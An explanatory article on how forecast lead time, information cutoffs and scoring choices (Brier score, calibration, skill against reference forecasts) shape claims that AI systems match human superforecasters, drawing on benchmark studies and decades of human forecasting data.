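# How forecast lead time shapes claims about AI forecasting ability

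## Lead time, the dates behind a forecast, and how forecasts are scored

A probabilistic forecast gives the chance that an event will happen, such as a 70% chance that a bill passes or a 5% chance that a volcano erupts by June. The forecast's lead time, which many sources call the horizon, is the time between making it and the moment when events determine its outcome. Someone forecasting an election the day before can use the final polls, while someone forecasting it a year ahead may not know who the candidates are. The two tasks require different abilities, but published accuracy scores often average results from both.

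That averaging matters for a run of results from 2026. In July the Forecasting Research Institute, in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, reported that several AI systems had probably caught up with elite human forecasters on its benchmark. In December Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, found human professionals on the forecasting platform Metaculus ahead of a team of bots by a margin well within chance. Most of the questions behind these results resolve within weeks or months. ForecastBench does include questions up to ten years out, but as Good Judgment, in *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)*, pointed out in the spring, the ones that had resolved by then skewed towards the shortest horizons. (Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has a stake in the matter.)

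### Forecasters, platforms and markets

These comparisons usually measure AI against superforecasters, people selected for their top accuracy in earlier forecasting tournaments. The term comes from the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who began collecting checkable predictions from political and economic experts in the 1980s and found them barely better than chance. Harford (2026) recounts in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* that Tetlock kept pursuing better forecasts and in 2015 described a small group of people with genuine skill.

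Forecasting platforms are websites that publish questions, with written rules for settling them, and collect probabilities from their users. Metaculus combines these probabilities into a "community prediction", a median that gives recent forecasts more weight (Metaculus, *FutureEval spring results*, 2026). On a prediction market, such as Kalshi or Polymarket, people trade contracts that pay $1 if an event happens and nothing if it does not, so a price of 80 cents implies a probability of about 80%. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (Yang, Mahns and colleagues, 2025) tests large language models (the kind of AI behind chatbots) on Kalshi questions and scores the market price as another forecaster alongside the models.

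### The dates behind one forecast

Suppose a platform publishes the question "Will the sitting mayor of Port Ellery win the election of 20 September 2026?" An AI system made of a language model and a news-search tool answers it.

| Date in 2026 | Name | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 31 January | Training cutoff | The model's training data contains little or nothing from after this date |
| 31 July | Retrieval cutoff | Latest publication date of the documents the model is meant to see |
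| 10 August | Freeze date | The organisers fix the question set and record the market price for later comparison |
| 21 August | Forecast date | The system gives its probability |
| 13 September | Question close | The platform stops accepting forecasts |
| 20 September | Outcome determined | The city votes, and the mayor loses |
| 2 October | Resolution | Officials certify the count, and the platform settles the question as No |

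The lead time is 30 days, from 21 August to 20 September. Counting to the resolution date would give 42 days, but the last 12 are only for administrative processing.

Effective lead time is the time between the newest information a forecaster could use and the moment when events determine the outcome. The newest document this system could find dates from 31 July, so its effective lead time is 51 days, three weeks longer than its nominal lead time. Small changes to the set-up can greatly change the effective lead time, even when the forecast date and nominal lead time stay the same. If the organisers put the market price of 10 August into the prompt, the effective lead time drops to 41 days, since the price reflects what traders knew that day. If they switch off the search tool and supply no price, it rises to 232 days, because the model has only its training data, which ends that long before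 the vote. A resident who makes a forecast on the same date as the system, after reading the local paper on the morning of 21 August, has an effective lead time of 30 days.

Gaps of this size occur in real tests. In *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, Li, Li and Cong (2026) gave six language models only the text of 3,000 Polymarket questions that had already resolved. Two of the models had a training cutoff of about October 2023, and half of the questions resolved on or after 30 June 2025. When those two models answered those questions, the effective lead time was at least about twenty months. The models on the leaderboard of FutureSearch, a forecasting company, have training cutoffs ranging from June 2025 to May 2026. The company warns that a later cutoff can improve a model's research even when the model has no knowledge of the outcomes.

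The end dates used to calculate lead time are also imprecise. Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) labels questions by the day Metaculus recorded a resolution, which can fall after the real-world event. Yang and colleagues group related questions into one event and date the event by whichever question settles last. One of their examples, whether President Trump would officially meet Emmanuel Macron in 2025, has the same end date as every other possible meeting on the list, so a lead time counted to that date could be months too long.

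When people forecast whether something will happen before a deadline, they don't know the forecast's lead time, because the event could happen on any day before then. For example, one question in the Metaculus spring tournament was whether OpenAI would file for a stock market listing before 15 March 2026. A filing on 1 February would have settled the question that day, but without a filing it would have stayed open until the deadline. Yes outcomes therefore tend to have shorter lead times than No outcomes.

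### Backtests and live evaluations

Li and colleagues ran a backtest, which tests a model on past questions while restricting it to information from before the outcome. Backtests are quick and can cover any lead time because the answers are already known. Their weakness is leakage, which occurs when information from after the supposed forecast date reaches the forecaster. A misdated search result can cause it, and so can training data that runs later than the organisers believed.

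A live evaluation records forecasts before anyone knows the outcome. The research group Epoch AI says ForecastBench, which works this way, carries no risk of training contamination. But nobody can score a one-year forecast live until the year is over, and by then newer models have usually replaced the one that made it. Live results therefore accumulate first at short lead times, which gives researchers who want to study long ones a strong incentive to use backtests. How far to trust backtests is disputed. In *AI forecasting in 2026*, a synthesis of eleven of its own analyses, Metaculus treats claims of superforecaster-level AI that rest on backtests as unproven, largely because of leakage.

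### The Brier score

The most common measure of accuracy for yes/no questions is the Brier score, the mean squared difference between forecast probabilities and outcomes, with 1 for an event that happened and 0 for one that did not:

BS = (1/N) × Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

Here N is the number of forecasts, pᵢ is the probability given in forecast i, and oᵢ is its outcome. Lower scores are better. An example with three forecasts shows the arithmetic.

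| Forecast | Outcome | Squared difference |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | Happened (1) | (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 |
| 30% | Did not happen (0) | (0.3 − 0)² = 0.09 |
| 60% | Did not happen (0) | (0.6 − 0)² = 0.36 |

The sum is 0.49, and dividing by three gives a Brier score of 0.163. A forecaster who is certain and right every time scores 0, one who answers 50% every time scores 0.25, and one who is certain and wrong every time scores 1. The third forecast was only slightly on the wrong side of 50%, but it accounts for almost three quarters of the sum.

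Brier (1950) introduced the score in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*. Glenn Brier worked at the US Weather Bureau and wanted a measure that gave forecasters no reason to report anything but their real opinion. (His original version adds the errors for "rain" and "no rain", so its values are twice today's.) Yang and colleagues illustrate why it works with an event whose true probability is 60%. A forecaster who says 60% can expect a score of 0.24, while one who says 100% can expect a worse score of 0.40. Counting correct guesses would rate the two equally, since both picked the more likely outcome.

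ForecastBench now converts Brier scores to a Brier Index, on which a constant forecast of 50% earns 50 and perfect foresight earns 100. The published figures fit the formula 100 × (1 − √BS), where BS is the Brier score. Superforecasters have an index of 80.3 on the benchmark's market questions, which come from forecasting platforms. Good Judgment converts that to a Brier score of about 0.039. Forecasters rank in the same order on both scales.

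### Calibration

Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If a well-calibrated forecaster gives many events a 10% chance, about one in ten happens. The table covers 100 forecasts by an invented forecaster.

| Stated probability | Forecasts | Events that happened | Share that happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 40 | 4 | 10% |
| 50% | 20 | 10 | 50% |
| 90% | 40 | 28 | 70% |

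This forecaster is well calibrated at 10% and 50% but badly overconfident at 90%. Researchers often condense such a table into the expected calibration error, the average gap between the first and last columns, weighted by the number of forecasts. This forecaster's error is 0.08. Yang and colleagues measured 0.042 for OpenAI's GPT-5, a 2025 model, and 0.069 for the market prices.

Good calibration does not by itself make forecasts informative. In the table 42 of the 100 events happened, so a person who answered 42% every time would have perfect calibration and a Brier score of 0.244. The overconfident forecaster scores 0.186, which is clearly better. A decomposition due to the meteorologist Allan Murphy shows where the difference comes from:

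0.186 = 0.016 (miscalibration) − 0.074 (separation) + 0.244 (uncertainty)

Separation measures how well the forecasts sort likely events from unlikely ones. Murphy calls this "resolution", but the term is unrelated to how a question resolves. Uncertainty depends only on how evenly the outcomes split between Yes and No, so the forecaster cannot affect it.

### Skill and the reference forecast

Because of that last term, a raw Brier score means little without some idea of how hard the questions were. The blogger Scott Alexander, in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026), remarks that even a 100% hit rate is unimpressive if the question is whether the sun will rise. Weather forecasters handle this by measuring skill, which the WMO's *WWRP/WGNE Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research* defines as accuracy relative to a reference forecast. A reference forecast is a simple or public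 forecast that serves for comparison, such as the base rate (how often events of this kind happen), the assumption of no change, or the market price. The skill score is the share of the reference forecast's error that a forecaster removes:

Skill = 1 − BS / BS_ref

A perfect forecaster gets a skill score of 1, one who matches the reference gets 0, and one who does worse gets a negative score. Against a reference that always forecasts 42%, the overconfident forecaster's skill score is 1 − 0.186/0.244, or about 0.24.

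Rare events show why the division is necessary. Suppose there are 100 questions on whether a particular government will fall this month, and three resolve Yes. A person who answers 3% every time gets a Brier score of 0.029 without having read anything about the governments. That is lower than the 0.039 that superforecasters scored on ForecastBench's market questions. A reference forecast that uses the base rate also scores 0.029, so the person's skill score is zero.

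Short lead times can produce flattering scores in the same way. If an event has a 1% chance of happening in any given week, its chance of happening within a year is about 41%. A forecaster who knows only these two probabilities can expect a Brier score of 0.010 on the one-week question and 0.241 on the one-year question. For a similar reason, Yang and colleagues warn against comparing raw Brier scores across horizons, and they use the market price at each point in time as a moving reference.

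A skill score therefore depends heavily on which reference an evaluator picks. According to *Climatology, persistence, and their linear combination as standards of reference*, a paper on weather forecasts, the agreed rule is to use the most accurate naive method. In the test by Li and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.1 scored 0.183 against 0.216 for the base rate, a skill of 0.15, while the smallest model, Qwen 7B, scored 0.234 and so had negative skill. In the test by Yang and colleagues, GPT-5 had almost the same raw score as Opus, 0.184, but the reference was the market price, which scored 0.187. GPT-5's skill was therefore under 0.02, well inside the margin of error, and the models had seen the market price before they answered. The two tests used different questions, so these results can't be used to rank the two models, but they show that nearly equal raw scores can produce very different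 skill scores.

A reference forecast also has a date. Suppose the market gave the mayor of Port Ellery a 50% chance of winning on the freeze date, 10 August, a scandal broke on the 15th, and the price fell to 30% by the 21st. If a newspaper reader says 35% on the 21st and the mayor loses, the reader's squared error is 0.1225. The reader's skill is 0.51 relative to the frozen price, which has an error of 0.25, but −0.36 relative to the price on the 21st, which has an error of 0.09. One question proves nothing about anyone's ability, but across hundreds of questions the same eleven-day advantage would make fresher news look like skill.

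## Why forecasts usually worsen with lead time and when they do not

News about an event keeps arriving until the event happens, so a forecaster who waits usually knows more. Simple algebra shows how much that knowledge improves the Brier score, and why the improvement is large on some questions and zero on others.

### The expected score of a perfect forecaster

Suppose that, on the information available, an event has a probability p of happening, and a perfectly calibrated forecaster says p. With probability p the event happens and the squared error is (1 − p)². With probability 1 − p it does not happen and the squared error is p². The expected score is therefore

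p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p)

A certain outcome gives 0, and a 50% chance gives the maximum of 0.25. A forecaster who says some other number, q, has an expected score of

p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

The first part is uncertainty that nobody with the same information could remove. The second part is the forecaster's own error.

News may move a calibrated probability up or down, but the average of the possible new values must equal the old one. If forecasters expected to raise their number tomorrow, they would already have a reason to raise it today. Mathematicians call a sequence with this property a martingale. Augenblick and Rabin (2019) illustrate this in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* with two coin tosses and the question of whether both will land heads. Before the first toss, the chance is 25%, which gives an expected score of 0.1875. After the first toss,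 the chance is either 50% or 0%, so the expected score is either 0.25 or 0, and the average is 0.125. After the second toss, the expected score is 0.

The first toss lowered the expected score by 0.0625, which is the square of the 25-point revision. This holds generally. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado (2026), in *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores*, prove that for a calibrated forecaster

expected score after news = expected score before − average of (new p − old p)²

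A square is never negative, so on a fixed question the expected score falls or stays level, on average, as the outcome approaches. But if the first coin lands heads, the forecaster moves from 25% to 50% and the expected score gets worse.

People do not update their forecasts perfectly. Augenblick and Rabin examined more than 3,000 forecasters who gave running probabilities on nearly 300 geopolitical events from 2011 to 2014. These forecasters revised their probabilities about 20% more than the fall in their uncertainty justified, which suggests that some revisions were overreactions. In a large sports betting market, price movements nearly matched the fall in uncertainty once the researchers had removed very brief price changes.

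A longer effective lead time can worsen a forecaster's score even if their reasoning is sound. In an example from Charpentier and Fernandes Machado, an event has a 90% chance in half of all cases and a 10% chance in the other half. A forecaster who can't tell the cases apart says 50% every time and scores 0.25, while one who can scores 0.09, which is better. Both are perfectly calibrated, but the first has less information.

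### Three kinds of question

The expected score rises faster with lead time for some questions than for others. The table gives the chance of Yes for three invented questions, with a perfect forecaster's expected score in brackets. For the index and the price, the days are trading days.

| Days ahead | Will a government with a 0.1% daily risk of falling fall within this time? | Will an index now 3% below a threshold close above it on that day? | Will a price be higher on that day than today? |
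|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.4% (0.004) | 6.7% (0.062) | 50% (0.25) |
| 7 | 0.7% (0.007) | 12.8% (0.112) | 50% (0.25) |
| 30 | 3.0% (0.029) | 29.2% (0.207) | 50% (0.25) |
| 100 | 9.5% (0.086) | 38.2% (0.236) | 50% (0.25) |
| 365 | 30.6% (0.212) | 43.8% (0.246) | 50% (0.25) |

If a government survives each day with probability 0.999, its chance of falling within h days is 1 − 0.999^h. For a forecaster who knows this probability, the expected Brier score is about 30 times higher, and so worse, at a year than at a week. It peaks at about 693 days, when the chance of falling is 50%. After that, the government is increasingly likely to have fallen, and by ten years the chance reaches 97% and the expected score drops to 0.025, slightly better than at 30 days.

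The index has a daily volatility of 1% and no trend. Its daily moves are independent, so the size of a typical move grows with the square root of time, from 2% over four days to 10% over 100. The threshold is 3% away, which is 1.5 typical moves over four days but only 0.3 over 100. The expected score rises mostly in the first month of lead time, then levels off just below 0.25.

Lead time makes no difference to the price question, because the price is as likely to go up as down over any period. (Share prices do tend to rise over many years, which moves the chance of a rise somewhat above 50%.) ForecastBench includes questions of this kind about company shares. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (Kevin Murphy, 2026) compares several forecasting systems on them at lead times of 7, 30 and 90 days, and all of them performed at chance. Murphy's own system had a Brier Index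 of 49.6, while always answering 50% would score 50.

A score like that is not evidence of poor forecasting. *On the Limits of Prediction* (Catt, 2026) shows that at each lead time, the available information limits how far any method can improve on the base rate. Catt's proof uses a logarithmic score instead of the Brier score, but with either score, a more sophisticated model can barely improve on the base rate when that limit is near zero.

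Raw scores at different lead times therefore reflect both skill and the difficulty of the questions. Suppose Ana answers only one-week questions about governments like the one in the table, and says 5% every time, about seven times the true chance. Ben answers only one-year questions and says 30.6%, the true chance. Ana's expected score is 0.009 and Ben's is 0.212, so Ana looks 24 times better. But Ana has a skill score of −0.27 and Ben has 0 when each is compared with a reference forecast that always gives the true base rate.

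In real tests, too, the choice of questions can affect scores far more than the choice of forecaster. Murphy ran 12 versions of a forecasting system on 400 ForecastBench questions. Differences between questions accounted for 62% of the variation in scores, while differences between versions accounted for 2.7%. Some questions, such as whether a vaccine for sepsis will exist by next month, are easy for everyone.

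### Following one question, or comparing short questions with long ones

The proof that expected scores fall applies to a single question with a fixed outcome date. It does not establish whether a question that ends next week is easier than a different one that ends next year. In *Range and Forecasting Accuracy*, the blogger niplav distinguishes between within-question comparisons, which follow the forecasts on one question as its outcome approaches, and between-question comparisons, which compare questions that run for a short time with questions that run longer.

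For the price question, comparing different questions and following a single question over time give opposite results. If a new question is asked each day, the expected score is 0.25 at every lead time, so a between-question comparison shows no decline. Now consider a single fixed question, whether the price in 100 trading days will be higher than it is today. The expected score starts at 0.25. After 50 days the price has usually moved away from its starting point, and a perfect forecaster's expected score averages 0.167. With four days left, it averages 0.045. If the price is then 3% below where it started, the forecaster faces the same problem as with the index at four days and gives a probability of 6.7%.

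Within-question results can also mislead if an evaluator drops the questions that have already settled. The ten-year question about the government starts with an expected score of 0.025. If the government is still standing after about eight years, its chance of falling in the time left has dropped to 50%, and the expected score is 0.25. Only about 5% of such questions are still open by then. The rest have settled as Yes and score 0, so the average over all of them is 0.013, lower than at the start. Someone who scored only the open questions would conclude that forecasts become ten times worse as the deadline approaches.

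A between-question comparison can even show accuracy improving with lead time, as in this invented example.

| Question (both resolve No) | Lead time | Forecast | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will the central bank raise rates at its next meeting? | 20 days | 50% | 0.25 |
| | 2 days | 40% | 0.16 |
| Will a vaccine for a neglected disease win approval this year? | 300 days | 10% | 0.01 |
| | 100 days | 5% | 0.0025 |

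The later forecast is more accurate on each of the four questions. Across all four together, however, forecasts made 100 days or more ahead have an average error of 0.006, compared with 0.205 for those made within 20 days. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox. Niplav found signs of it on PredictionBook, a forecasting site for hobbyists, though the pattern on Metaculus was less clear.

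Forecasts do not always worsen with lead time, partly because of how people choose questions. Niplav suggests that long-range questions more often concern things that scientists model well, such as population growth or the climate, while short-range ones concern markets, elections and the weather. Some systems also become easier to predict as they settle down. A double pendulum (one pendulum hanging from the end of another) swings chaotically, so its position a second from now is hard to predict, but an hour from now it will be hanging straight down.

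Seasons can also make a later date easier to forecast than an earlier one. Murphy gives the example of predicting whether the French town of Mont-de-Marsan would be warmer on a later date than on 26 October 2025. It was warmer a week later, but that depended on that week's weather. A forecaster could tell that late January would probably be colder just from the temperatures of past Januaries. Catt therefore treats predictability as a profile across lead times, which can fall, rise at a seasonal interval and fall again.

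A trend can also make a question easier at longer lead times. The interest rate on six-month US Treasury bills fell from about 5.25% to about 3.5% between 2024 and 2026. ForecastBench included questions, at several lead times, on whether the rate would rise from its level in late October 2025. The rate rose briefly, so the one-week question resolved Yes, but it then kept falling and the next questions resolved No. A forecaster who followed the trend would have missed the first question and got the others right. Murphy judged that only about 8 of the 36 economic series in the test had strong trends and that 18 moved more or less at random.

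### Where the errors come from

The forecaster's own error, (q − p)², has different causes at different lead times. In the last days before an outcome, the decisive fact is often already public, and the main danger is that the forecaster doesn't know it. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (Wang, Wang and Deng, 2026) backtested eight AI models on 287 questions with a forecast date of 1 July 2026. One question was whether the Bank of Korea would hold its interest rate on 16 July. Without a search tool, the models extrapolated from a long run of holds and gave another hold a 60% to 83% chance. With search, they found that the bank's committee had split at its last vote and that its governor had given guidance on rates. No model then gave a hold more than a 30% chance, and the bank raised the rate.

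Shortly before an event resolves, access to news can matter more to a forecast than anything else, so Yang and colleagues exclude forecasts made in the last three hours. Missing facts can reduce accuracy just as much in more specialised work. *Global Merger-Arbitrage Forecasting with Language Models* (2026) examines the 100 worst errors of a model that predicted whether company mergers would go through. Another model classified 60 of these errors as mainly caused by missing, stale or incorrect information. In one case, the forecasting model gave a 98% chance to a deal that failed. It had not seen the terms of the offer, which required acceptance by two-thirds of shareholders.

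More news does not always help, because a forecaster can weigh it badly. In the test by Wang and colleagues, search changed forecasts from worse than a constant 50% to better on 41 questions, but from better to worse on 11. One question was whether India's space agency would launch an uncrewed test flight by 15 September. Two of the models gave more weight to a launch window circulated on social media than to a more recent statement from the head of the programme, who expected the launch at the end of the year or later. The flight did not launch by the deadline. News can also fail to help because the public consensus is sometimes wrong. The models gave Disney's live-action *Moana* a 72% to 99% chance of taking more than $56.6 million in its opening weekend, in line with industry forecasts, but it took $43.1 million.

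Reading the resolution rules carefully also matters most close to the deadline. Suppose a minister announces on 28 June that she will step down on 5 July, and the question is whether she will leave office by 30 June. Someone who read the headline but not the rule might forecast 97% and get a squared error of 0.94. A year earlier, moving the deadline by a week would hardly have changed the forecast. The temperature question could mislead forecasters in a similar way, because its text gave a reading of 14.4°C from 16 October, but its rule compared later temperatures with the 26 October reading of 11.7°C. Wang and colleagues saw a related mistake when they asked models whether the US Mint would release a coin bearing Donald Trump's likeness by mid-September. The models applied the slow production timetable of a gold coin to every Trump coin and missed a $1 coin that the Mint released on a fast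 track.

At long range there is usually no decisive fact to find, and small errors in estimated rates of change add up. Suppose a forecaster believes the government's daily risk of falling is 0.2% when it is really 0.1%. At one week, this error adds 0.00005 to the expected score. At one year, the forecaster says 52% instead of 31%, which adds 0.045. A small trend also matters more at longer range. An average rise of 0.02% a day in the table's index increases its chance of closing above the threshold from 6.7% to 7.2% at four days, but from 38% to 46% at 100 days.

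Base rates can also correct a forecaster who relies too heavily on the news. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (2026) describes questions on whether a big institution would do something within three months of announcing it. These questions almost always resolved No, because bodies such as the EU work slowly. The same announcement would be much stronger evidence for Yes if the deadline were longer, so the forecaster needs to know how long such plans usually take.

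A base rate is useful only while the conditions behind it last. Over a year or more, a new law, a war or a new technology can change them. Even if nobody can foresee the particular shock, a long-range forecaster can allow for the chance of one by giving probabilities further from 0% and 100%.

Models that forecast well without news are not necessarily good at finding it. Among the eight models Wang and colleagues tested, accuracy without search was only weakly related to how much search helped (a rank correlation of 0.24). The number of pages a model read predicted the gain much better (0.83). Claude Opus 5.5 was the most accurate without search, with a Brier Index of 55.0, but it read less than one page per question and gained only 2.4 points. Kimi K3 started at 51.4, read far more and gained 5.8 points, so the two scored almost the same with search. Opus also had the latest training cutoff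 in the group, June 2026, so part of its advantage without search may have come from a shorter effective lead time.

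## How human forecasters' accuracy changes with lead time

Who makes a forecast can matter more than how far ahead they make it. Between 2011 and 2015, the research arm of the US intelligence community ran the geopolitical forecasting tournament that produced the first superforecasters. Superforecasters looking 300 days ahead were more accurate than regular participants looking 100 days ahead. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, cites this result from Tetlock's book *Superforecasting* and warns that it might not hold for other subjects, since information about the weather is useful for days while information about the climate is useful for decades. The tournament's questions mostly concerned events between a month and a year away, and the organisers picked questions on which a reasonable answer would fall between 10% and 90%.

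### Superforecasters and the public up to 300 days ahead

Good Judgment, the company that grew out of the winning team, later published a similar comparison for 2015 to 2021. In *Superforecasters*, Karvetski (2021) analysed 108 questions on elections, the economy, COVID-19 and other subjects. The company had put each question to both its superforecasters and users of Good Judgment Open, a website where anyone can sign up to forecast. The questions stayed open for 214 days on average, and 219 superforecasters and 14,179 members of the public answered at least one.

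Karvetski compared only forecasts that the two groups made on the same question on the same day, so that both had access to the same news. This produced 16,358 pairings.

| Measure (lower is better) | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Average error of individual forecasts | 0.166 | 0.259 |
| Error of the group's combined forecast | 0.146 | 0.195 |
| Miscalibration, all lead times together | 0.014 | 0.068 |

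The first two rows use Brier's original scale, so they need halving before any comparison with the other scores here.

Karvetski also plotted average error against the number of days until resolution. The public's error just before resolution was about the same as the superforecasters' error 30 days out. The public's error 30 days out was higher than the superforecasters' error on any day up to 300 days out.

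The superforecasters' flat curve is less certain than the gap between the groups. A typical question closed after about seven months, so the averages at 300 days come from a smaller set of long-running questions, which may have been easier. Accuracy could therefore have improved steeply on each question as its closing date approached, even though the average across questions stayed flat.

Karvetski does not explain how the company, which has a commercial stake in the comparison, chose the 108 questions. For each day, the comparison counts only the forecasts that people entered or revised that day, and leaves out older forecasts that were still standing. This probably helped the public, who made only 2.8 forecasts per question, compared with almost 11 for superforecasters, and whose standing forecasts would therefore have been more out of date. On the other hand, the superforecasters were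 a selected, committed group, while the public were mostly casual visitors. The average superforecaster answered 25 of the questions, and the average member of the public answered fewer than three.

Some of the public's extra error was random disagreement, which averaging removes, so combining forecasts cut the superforecasters' advantage from 36% to 25%. The public was also overconfident, as outcomes its members gave almost no chance (0.4% on average) happened 6.5% of the time. Karvetski measured calibration only across all lead times together, so the superforecasters could have been less well calibrated at 300 days than at three, despite their excellent overall figure.

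### Hobbyists on Metaculus and PredictionBook

Two hobbyist sites have records that go back further. For *Range and Forecasting Accuracy*, niplav collected about 44,000 individual forecasts on 13,356 PredictionBook questions. Metaculus did not publish individual forecasts, so niplav used about 48,000 readings of its community prediction on 557 questions. PredictionBook users write and settle their own questions. niplav measured lead time to the day someone recorded the answer, which can overstate the lead time.

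| Comparison | Metaculus | PredictionBook |
|---|---|---|
| All forecasts: correlation between lead time and Brier score | 0.02 | −0.02 |
| Between questions: correlation between a question's length and its average Brier score | −0.01 | −0.05 |
| Within questions: average rise in Brier score per extra day of lead time | 0.0030 | 0.0025 |

A positive number means that forecasts were worse at longer lead times. Accuracy declined substantially only in the within-question comparison. The between-question figure for Metaculus could easily be due to chance, and the one for PredictionBook is statistically significant but tiny.

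The within-question slopes are better evidence of the effect's direction than of its size. If the Metaculus slope continued in a straight line, the average score would pass 1, the worst possible score, at a lead time of about 315 days. Short questions may partly explain why the slope is so steep, because a question that lasts a week can go from complete uncertainty to near certainty in days, and that rate of change can't continue for a year. For PredictionBook, niplav had to drop all questions with fewer than ten forecasts to get a sensible result, which left 849 questions.

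Niplav also tried to estimate the lead time at which forecasts become no better than a constant 50%, but this evidently can't be determined from the data. One type of curve gave 3.6 years for Metaculus and 18 years for PredictionBook. Another, which fitted the data only slightly worse, gave 75 days and less than one day, respectively.

A follow-up analysis that niplav cites helps explain why long-range forecasts did not look worse. It compares the actual Brier score of 47,548 PredictionBook forecasts by 1,846 people with the score expected if the forecasts were perfectly calibrated, which is the average of p(1 − p).

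| Lead time | Forecasts | Actual score | Expected score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 year | 36,248 | 0.162 | 0.138 | 0.024 |
| 1–3 years | 7,081 | 0.162 | 0.139 | 0.023 |
| 3–5 years | 2,850 | 0.149 | 0.126 | 0.023 |
| Over 5 years | 1,369 | 0.140 | 0.118 | 0.022 |

The actual score improves at long range by almost exactly as much as the expected score. Forecasts for distant dates were closer to 0% or 100%, mostly to 0%. People seem to have asked long-range questions whose answers they could be fairly sure of, usually No.

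Calibration, however, got worse with lead time, as events increasingly happened less often than forecasters predicted. According to a correction fitted to half of the data, events forecast at 80% had about a 74% chance of happening when the lead time was under a year, but only a 58% chance when it was over five years. The correction was rough, and on the other half of the data it worked well only for lead times under a year. One possible reason for the bias is that people hesitate to give a very low probability to something that sounds plausible and has years to happen.

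This bias hardly affects the difference column because its effects on low and high forecasts cancel. If only 5% of events forecast at 10% happen, those forecasts have a Brier score of 0.05, better than the expected 0.09. If only 58% of events forecast at 80% happen, the score is 0.29, much worse than the expected 0.16. The average Brier score can therefore hold steady or improve while the high forecasts become unreliable.

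The same analysis covered 798 Metaculus questions. The community prediction scored 0.151 at lead times under a year, and 0.167 and 0.169 in two longer bands. All three scores were about 0.02 better than expected for a calibrated forecaster, which means the community was too cautious. Its calibration was very good at lead times under a year. At longer lead times, events again happened less often than predicted, although there were few high forecasts to judge by.

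Scores varied more with how many forecasts a person had made than with lead time. PredictionBook users who made a single forecast had an average score of 0.245, slightly worse than the 0.242 they would have got by always answering 41%, the rate at which events happened for the least active users. The 76 people with more than 100 forecasts averaged 0.153. Both groups had average lead times of about 11 months. The difference between their scores, 0.092, is about four times the difference between the scores for the shortest and longest lead times in the table. Practice may not be the cause, since the most active users scored no better on their last 50 forecasts than on their first 50, though the later questions may have been harder. People who forecast well may be more likely to continue.

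### The shortage of data beyond two years

Half of the forecasts in niplav's data had lead times of about four months or less, and fewer than a quarter were for more than a year ahead. The longest on Metaculus was under four years. Newer projects are too recent to provide longer-range results. The superforecasters on ForecastBench, for example, gave their forecasts in July 2024. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* points out that a proper experiment on ten-year forecasts would take at least ten years. Old predictions are a poor substitute because many are too vague to score and few include probabilities.

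The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament provides some evidence about accuracy at lead times of two to three years. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute recruited 80 superforecasters and 89 experts to forecast threats to humanity and related trends. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that participants stopped updating on 31 October 2022. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved, all with lead times under three years.

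The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate on these questions, and both easily beat a sample of educated members of the public. But individual forecasters did not beat two simple reference forecasts, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There was weak evidence that this median beat the no-change forecast, but none that it beat the trend forecast.

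Part of the reason is that many questions concerned rare events that did not happen or quantities that kept moving as before. When participants made large errors, they had often misjudged how fast something would change. AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%. Participants also overestimated how fast the price of hydrogen made with renewable electricity would fall. The median superforecaster expected it to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024 and the median expert expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50.

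No single adjustment for lead time would have corrected both mistakes. Several of the questions also depended on the same surprise, the pace of AI progress, so the 38 questions provide less independent evidence than 38 unrelated ones would, and certainly too little to measure calibration separately at one, two and three years. Participants' accuracy on these questions had almost no correlation with their views of the risks by 2100. The next large group of questions resolves in 2030.

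### Five, ten and 25 years

Tetlock's first big study, published in 2005, covered lead times of up to five years. As Collins describes in *Expert Political judgment*, experts divided ten points among three possible outcomes, such as low, medium or high economic growth. They barely beat chance, which meant giving each outcome a third of the points. Tetlock later wrote, in a passage that Kokotajlo quotes, that the experts' accuracy "declined toward chance five years out".

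Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024), in *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics*, found that accuracy fell as lead time grew, at a rate that depended on the region, the period and the subject. They reject some readers' conclusion that forecasting beyond five years is futile, because the study those readers were interpreting had no data on longer lead times.

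However, Tetlock had also collected a few longer forecasts, which could be scored by 2022. In 1988, 13 people judged whether each country on a list would declare itself a nuclear power within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997, 34 people did the same for a similar list and also judged whether various national borders would change. Tetlock and colleagues counted participants as experts if the subject was central to their work. The table gives Brier scores for the forecasts and for a base-rate reference, in which every event gets a probability equal to the share of events that happened. Nobody could have known that share in advance, so the reference is hard to beat.

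| Subject | Years ahead | Share that happened | Base-rate reference | Non-experts | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 5 | 2% | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| | 10 | 10% | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| | 25 | 12% | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Borders | 5 | 10% | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| | 10 | 13% | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| | 25 | 23% | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

Raw scores got worse with lead time in every column, but skill did not always fall. The nuclear experts showed no clear skill at five years, when almost nothing had happened and the reference forecast was nearly perfect, but at 25 years their error was about half the reference's. On borders, where expertise did not help, both groups had about a third less error than the reference at five and ten years but only about an eighth less at 25.

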